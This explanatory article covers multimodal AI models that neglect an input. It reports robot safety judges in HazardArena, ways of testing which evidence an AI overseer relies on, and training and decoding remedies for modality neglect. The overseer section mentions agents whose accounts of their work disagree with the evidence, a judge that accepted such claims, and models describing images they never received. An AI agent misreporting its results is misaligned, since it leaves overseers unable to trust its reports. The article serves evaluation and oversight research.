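A robot's overseer may have to judge whether an action is safe before the robot takes it. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 51 risky household tasks in simulation and pairs unsafe scenes with safe ones that require similar movements. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stove in the unsafe one. After training only on safe tasks, the policy π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of their unsafe counterparts. On a real robot arm with harmless substitutes, the figures were 46.0% and 39.6%.

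The researchers then added a vision-language model as a safety judge that could stop the robot. They compared its verdicts when it had text, an image or both.

| Judge | Input | Unsafe cases caught (%) | False alarms on safe cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | text | 100.0 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | image | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | text and image | 86.7 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | text | 91.6 | 25.0 |
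| Qwen3-VL-32B | image | 24.2 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | text and image | 83.3 | 13.8 |

Text alone caught most unsafe cases, and adding the image roughly halved the false alarms. Chen and colleagues conclude that text helps the judge catch hazards and vision makes it more precise. But the image also made both judges miss more hazards, so it may just have made them more lenient. Balanced accuracy rose by only about one percentage point for each judge. For the larger judge, we can calculate d′, a standard measure of how well it distinguishes safe from unsafe cases regardless of how readily it raises an alarm. It is about 2.05 with or without the image.

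The instructions differ between the safe and unsafe versions and often name the danger, such as inserting a fork into a power strip, so the judges' success with text alone does not mean that they neglected the image. An image by itself may not reveal what the robot is about to do, which helps to explain the poor results without text. Even with both inputs, the larger judge caught none of the property hazards and described throwing away valuables as harmless.

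### Checking which evidence decides the verdict

Developers can test which evidence an overseer relies on by removing one source at a time and having it judge the same runs again. They should count accepted failures and rejected successes separately, because *HazardArena* shows that an added input can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. An unchanged verdict may mean only that the removed source was redundant in that run. Developers can't rely on the overseer's own explanation of its verdict, because models can describe images they never received.

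Swapping evidence is more informative than removing it, because the overseer still receives every kind of input. Developers can pair the screenshots of a failed run with the account from a successful run of the same task, and vice versa. The overseer's verdict should match the screenshots for anything visible on screen. Swapping the instructions of two similar tasks, as in *AgentHorizon*, tests whether the overseer compares the run with what the user requested. Each swap must change the correct verdict, as with the altered scenarios used to test ordinary safety replies.

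The test set also needs enough runs in which the agent's account and the evidence disagree, including near misses. If accounts are right in 95% of test runs, an overseer that reads only the account and believes it will score 95%. The judge in *EVIDENT* (2026) agreed with people on about 90% of runs, but in one case it accepted an agent's claims about photographs even though the evidence did not fully support those claims. Evaluations should therefore score accuracy on the disagreements separately, and distinguish false reports of success from false reports of failure.

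Developers can also build a removal check into everyday use. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier scores each run with and without the relevant screenshots to expose discrepancies, and gives screenshots precedence over the agent's claims. It accepted only 1% and 8% of failed runs in the two datasets, but rejected 32% and 31% of successful ones. The researchers credit several design choices together for these results, so the contribution of the double scoring is unknown.

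## Ways to restore a neglected input

Kamin's rats learned about the light when a stronger shock made the outcome surprising again. Many remedies for neglected inputs in AI models work similarly, by leaving errors that only the neglected input can correct. Others change how much weight a trained model gives an input, which can work only if the model has already learned to use that input. Whether a remedy works is therefore evidence about why the model neglected the input.

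### Slowing the stronger input down

If one input removes most of the error before a network has learned from another, slowing the learning from the first input should help. Peng and colleagues developed this idea in 2022 with a method called gradient modulation, which compares how well each modality predicts the answer and shrinks the updates to the encoder for the better predictor. According to *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026), they showed that the better-performing modality dominates training and leaves the weaker ones poorly learned.

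Huang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition*, apply the brake only early in training, when the leading encoder is learning fastest. For a network with one encoder for sound and one for video, their method, InfoReg, has four steps:

1. Train normally for two epochs (passes through the data). After every epoch, record each encoder's average squared gradient, a rough measure of how much information it is taking in.
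2. On each later batch, score how well each modality predicts the correct answer by itself, and find the one that is ahead.
3. Check whether the leader's average squared gradient grew by more than a set fraction between the last two epochs. If it did not, update the network normally.
4. If it did, add the penalty (α/2)‖w − w′‖² to the loss. Here w is the leading encoder's current weights, w′ is its weights at the end of the previous epoch, and α increases with its lead. The penalty holds the encoder back while the other one learns.

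The table shows accuracy on CREMA-D, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions.

| Training method | Sound and video (%) | Sound alone (%) | Video alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 66.6 | 59.0 | 35.1 |
| Gradient modulation | 68.7 | 56.8 | 39.5 |
| InfoReg | 71.9 | 60.0 | 49.7 |
| Joint training with a separate loss for each modality | 70.8 | 60.5 | 55.2 |
| InfoReg with separate losses | 75.7 | 61.6 | 61.2 |

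Doubling the length of ordinary training left video at 35.4%, so a lack of time does not explain its weakness.

The separate losses are the most informative test of the cause. With its own loss, the video encoder learns from its own errors, regardless of what the sound already predicts. Learning equations before Rescorla and Wagner similarly compared the outcome with the strength of each cue separately, and under such a rule cues should stop competing. Accuracy on video alone rose by 20 points, more than InfoReg achieved without separate losses. A shared error therefore seems to cause much of the neglect in this network. However, the network combines its encoders' outputs only at the end, the arrangement most prone to competition.

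Developers can also train the weaker encoder before joining it to the stronger one. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* trained the sound encoder separately for 5 epochs and varied how long the video encoder was trained separately. As the video encoder's separate training increased from 1 epoch to 100, final accuracy on CREMA-D rose from 60.1% to 81.3%. Some of this gain may come from the additional training, although doubling joint training had almost no effect in the InfoReg experiment.

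Too much separate training can reverse the competition, as blocking predicts, because the network then uses the video to eliminate its error before it learns from the sound. The full method therefore estimates how much information about the answer is unique to each modality and how much is available only from the two combined. It pauses training of the encoder whose modality has more unique information, and starts joint training when the information available only from the combination peaks. The average gain across four datasets was 7.7%.

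### Examples the dominant input cannot solve

With either approach, an input may still be redundant. If the sound and video always agree, a network that has learned from both can rely on the video alone without losing accuracy. The data then have to change, as in VQAv2, which paired each question with two images that had different answers.

*Seeing What Should Be Heard* (Ma and Lin, 2026) does this for models that take images and sound. It takes two recordings with different answers to the same question and combines each picture with each sound. The correct answers to "Is there a cello sound?" are as follows.

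| | Cello playing | Trumpet playing |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a cello | yes | no |
| Picture of a trumpet | yes | no |

Ordinary data contain only the combinations in which picture and sound agree, so either input gives the answer. When the data include all four combinations of two pictures and two sounds, neither the picture nor its match with the sound predicts the answer to a question about what is audible. The picture does determine the answer to questions about what is visible, so a model trained on both kinds of question can't succeed by always favouring one modality.

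Ma and Lin measure the shortcut as the effect of swapping the picture on the model's preference between the two answers, divided by the combined effects of swapping picture and sound. For questions about sound, this share should be zero. It was 0.56 in their starting model and 0.22 after training on 6,176 examples built in this way. After training, the model's written answers also followed the sound 13.7 percentage points more often when picture and sound disagreed, and accuracy on unaltered recordings did not fall.

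The starting model already responded to sound almost as strongly as to the picture, so it had learned to use sound. Its earlier training had not required it to distinguish the two. The neglect of sound therefore fits redundancy between sound and picture better than a failure to learn about sound.

Removing the picture worked less well than contradicting it, leaving the picture's share about twice as high. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, examples with sound alone should eventually reduce the picture's strength to zero, because the sound comes to predict the answer by itself. But a network can use the sound when there is no picture and still follow the picture when there is one.

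Rewarding models for using the right modality did not work either. Ma and Lin tried six versions of reinforcement learning, and none removed the shortcut. Four versions used a judge model to score the model's description of its input. Ma and Lin tested three of those four on the full set of questions, and all three strengthened the picture's influence. The reward is also a poor indicator of such problems. In *Escape the Language Prior* (2026), an audio model's reward climbed to 0.83 while its average written reasoning shrank from 62.6 words to 1.75. Reasoning that short leaves developers nothing to check, though it does not prove that the model stopped using the audio.

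New examples also have to cover the situations where the neglect occurs. Xie and Alanwar trained a robot policy on scenes where the layout revealed the task and scenes where it did not, and the policy followed swapped instructions only in the second kind.

### Making a robot policy use its instruction

Recording new robot demonstrations is expensive, so Lian and colleagues tried to get more from existing ones. Their method, LangForce, adds 64 learned tokens that carry all the information from the vision-language model to the part that produces movements. Each token can draw only on earlier tokens. In one branch of training, the learned tokens come before the instruction and reflect only the image. In the other, they come after it and reflect both. Training also encourages a high value of

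log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

where p is probability, ℓ is the instruction, a is the action and v is the image. This measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction once the action is known. Averaged over the demonstrations, it is the information that the instruction adds about the action, which is zero if each scene has only one instruction. The objective therefore can't extract information that the demonstrations lack.

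The implementation also departs from the formula by using the learned tokens from the image-only branch in place of the action. These tokens depend only on the image, so they contain no information about the instruction beyond what is already in the image. It is therefore unclear why the extra term should strengthen the instruction's influence.

The method nevertheless improved performance. On SimplerEnv, the simulator that differs from the training data, success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the learned tokens without the rest of the method gave 57.5%. On a real robot arm picking and placing four kinds of vegetable, success rose from 59.2% to 80.8%. But success rates alone don't show whether the policy follows its instructions more closely or just handles objects better.

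LangForce takes more compute to train but no more to run, because the robot uses only the branch with the instruction. Lian and colleagues still think the more fundamental solution is to use scenes that allow several tasks.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* instead trains a policy on images and movements alone, freezes it, then adds language. *APT* also trains the action-producing component without language first. Freezing leaves all the remaining error for the instruction to correct, whereas training on images first could otherwise block learning about language. Suppose the image has a strength of 0.5 in an ambiguous scene when the instruction arrives, and both cues have the same learning rate. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, they split the remaining error of 0.5 equally, so the instruction gains 0.25. If the image's strength is frozen, the instruction gains the full 0.5. In a scene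 with only one task, the image already predicts the action, so the instruction gains almost nothing whether or not the image's strength is frozen.

### Paraphrases and a subtracted prior

Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, combine a change in training with a change at the time of action. During training, a language model rewrites each instruction in several ways, and the policy learns to make the same movement for all of them. When the robot acts, the policy scores possible movements with and without the instruction. It then combines the scores:

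s(without) + γ [s(with) − s(without)]

Suppose a robot tends to grasp a red cup. Without an instruction, it scores the red cup 2 and a blue cup 0. When told to take the blue cup, it scores red 2 and blue 1.5, so it still takes the red one. With γ at 1.5, the blue cup's score rises to 2.25 while the red cup's stays at 2, so the robot takes the blue cup.

Zhan and colleagues tested this on two policies, π0 and π0.5. In one set of tests, they mostly damaged the instructions, for example by deleting words. In the other, they used LIBERO-Goal, where the scene does not reveal the task, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

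| Average success (%) | π0, damaged | π0, reworded | π0.5, damaged | π0.5, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 52.4 | 45.1 | 75.9 | 75.6 |
| Subtraction only | 64.5 | 49.3 | 84.4 | 76.4 |
| Paraphrases only | 71.8 | 66.8 | 77.9 | 75.6 |
| Both | 82.2 | 65.5 | 87.0 | 78.7 |

The large gains on damaged instructions are poor evidence of instruction following. The tests include an empty instruction and "Do something", which a robot passes by completing the scene's usual task. With an empty instruction, subtraction alone raised π0's success rate from 25.2% to 63.4%. If the no-instruction scores also come from an empty instruction, the bracketed term in the formula is zero, and the improvement would have to come from a difference in training.

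The reworded instructions are a better test because the policy needs them. Subtraction added only 4.2 points for π0 and 0.8 for π0.5, whereas paraphrases added 21.7 points for π0. This suggests that unfamiliar wording was a bigger problem for π0 than a low weight on language. Neither method made much difference to π0.5. A very large γ worsened performance when the instruction was damaged, because it also amplified the errors.

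### Acting before the shortcut forms

Kleinman and colleagues recommend training on all modalities from the start because early disturbances can do lasting damage to networks with two inputs. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) tested whether the timing of a remedy also matters, using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about videos.

Xu measured the shortcut by shuffling the frames of videos that accompanied 640 questions about the order of events. The shortcut score, which is the share of answers that stayed the same after shuffling, started between 0.75 and 0.78. It jumped to 0.91 between about steps 16 and 24 of training, and a second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same curve.

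To restore the neglected input, Xu penalized correct answers that stayed the same after shuffling. Xu applied this penalty for 50 steps to copies of the model from three points in training.

| Start of the penalty | Shortcut score under the penalty |
|---|---|
| Before the jump | fell to 0.60 |
| During the jump | fell to about 0.74–0.78 |
| After the jump | stayed at about 0.78–0.88 |

The late penalty had less effect, but it still lowered the score, which had been about 0.91 without it. The late copy also started from a higher score. In another run, with the same penalty from the start, the score rose to 0.89 and then fell to 0.67 within 150 steps. A shortcut can therefore form and later weaken under an unchanged penalty, so a longer late penalty might have worked. These results show that acting early is more efficient for one model, but they do not show that a shortcut eventually becomes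 impossible to remove.

The penalty also sharply reduced accuracy, from 82% without it to 61% with a penalty of 1 and 55% with a penalty of 2. Xu suggests that the shortcut had inflated accuracy and that the penalty removed the inflated part. But the penalty also gives the model a reason to answer wrongly when the order of the frames makes no difference. A correct answer in the right format normally earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one earns 0.1. With a penalty of 1, a correct answer earns 0 if the model still gives it after the frames are shuffled. This incentive could lower both accuracy and the shortcut score without making the model watch more closely. Rewarding correct answers on pairs of videos with different answers would avoid this problem.

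### Changing the balance at the time of the answer

If a model has learned to use an input but gives it too little weight, developers should be able to correct this without retraining. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model*, using 2,000 cases in which a picture and a passage conflicted. All the models they tested were more than 95% accurate when given only the picture or only the passage.

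Researchers ran each question twice, once with an instruction to trust the picture and once with an instruction to trust the passage, and recorded the model's internal activity each time. The average difference between the recordings gave a direction, which they added to the model's activity while it answered. In Qwen2-VL-7B, this raised the share of answers that followed the picture from 15.3% to 48.1%, compared with 32.3% for a plain instruction to trust the picture.

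This is strong evidence that the model could use pictures it had been neglecting. The model still followed the picture less than half the time, although it could almost always read the picture when there was no passage. On a test with misleading text, steering raised accuracy from 27.6% to 34.2%, no better than a plain instruction (34.5%). Steering also requires a preliminary run to find the direction, and steering too strongly made the output repetitive and meaningless.

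Timing within an answer may also matter. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, asked models to name a fruit in a picture and then solve an unrelated maths problem. Attention to the picture peaked at the fruit's name. When it was blocked at that point, models guessed from language or denied that they could see the picture. Gupta and colleagues multiply attention to the relevant input by a factor β only for the parts of the answer that depend on it, then rescale all attention to add up to 1. If the picture receives 10% of attention and β is 3, its share becomes 0.3/1.2, or 25%. They report that this improved performance, but it requires knowing which input each part of the answer should come from.

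Other methods compare a model's predictions with and without an input during decoding and amplify the difference, much as Zhan and colleagues do for robots. Ma and Lin report that two such methods improved accuracy on questions about imagined sounds by 2.8 and 5.7 points from a baseline of 73.0%. Their own retraining method raised accuracy by 5.8 points, but from a lower baseline of 61.9%. The decoding methods need no training data but require extra computation for every answer.

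None of these adjustments can supply a connection that the model never learned. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, instructed four robot policies to pick up a visible object other than the usual one. The robots still went for the usual object in 86.5% to 98.3% of simulated trials, although classifiers could identify the requested object from the policies' internal activity. The classifiers' success is unsurprising, since the instruction names the object. Attention from the new name could stay on the old object, which suggests that the policy had not linked the name to the right thing in the image. If so, amplifying the instruction would not guide the arm to the requested object. The two policies that had also learned to predict future video frames did no better.

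### More signals and more weight

Adding a redundant signal does not fix the problem. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, a coloured square identified the task in every training image, but the policy learned almost nothing about the square. A robot's policy could likewise ignore a warning marker in its view if the training scenes always revealed the danger without the marker.

Equal reliance on every input is also the wrong goal. *Asymmetric Reinforcing against Multi-modal Representation Bias* (2025) found that most balancing methods make a network worse at using its dominant modality. On CREMA-D, for example, gradient modulation lowered accuracy on sound alone by about two points. *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning* (2025) argues that reliance on each modality should be inversely proportional to its variance, as in reliability weighting. On one dataset of sounds and videos,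 the best ratio of sound to video was 3 to 1.

The earlier ruler example shows how equal weights can do harm. The estimate from the image was typically off by 0.02 and the one from the text by 0.04. If their errors are independent, the ideal weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a typical error of about 0.018. Equal weights give about 0.022, which is worse than the 0.02 from using the image alone.

The right balance also depends on the task. When Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL translate picture captions from English into Turkish, steering it towards the text raised its score on a standard translation measure from 8.9 to 10.2, while telling it to rely on the picture lowered the score to 8.2.
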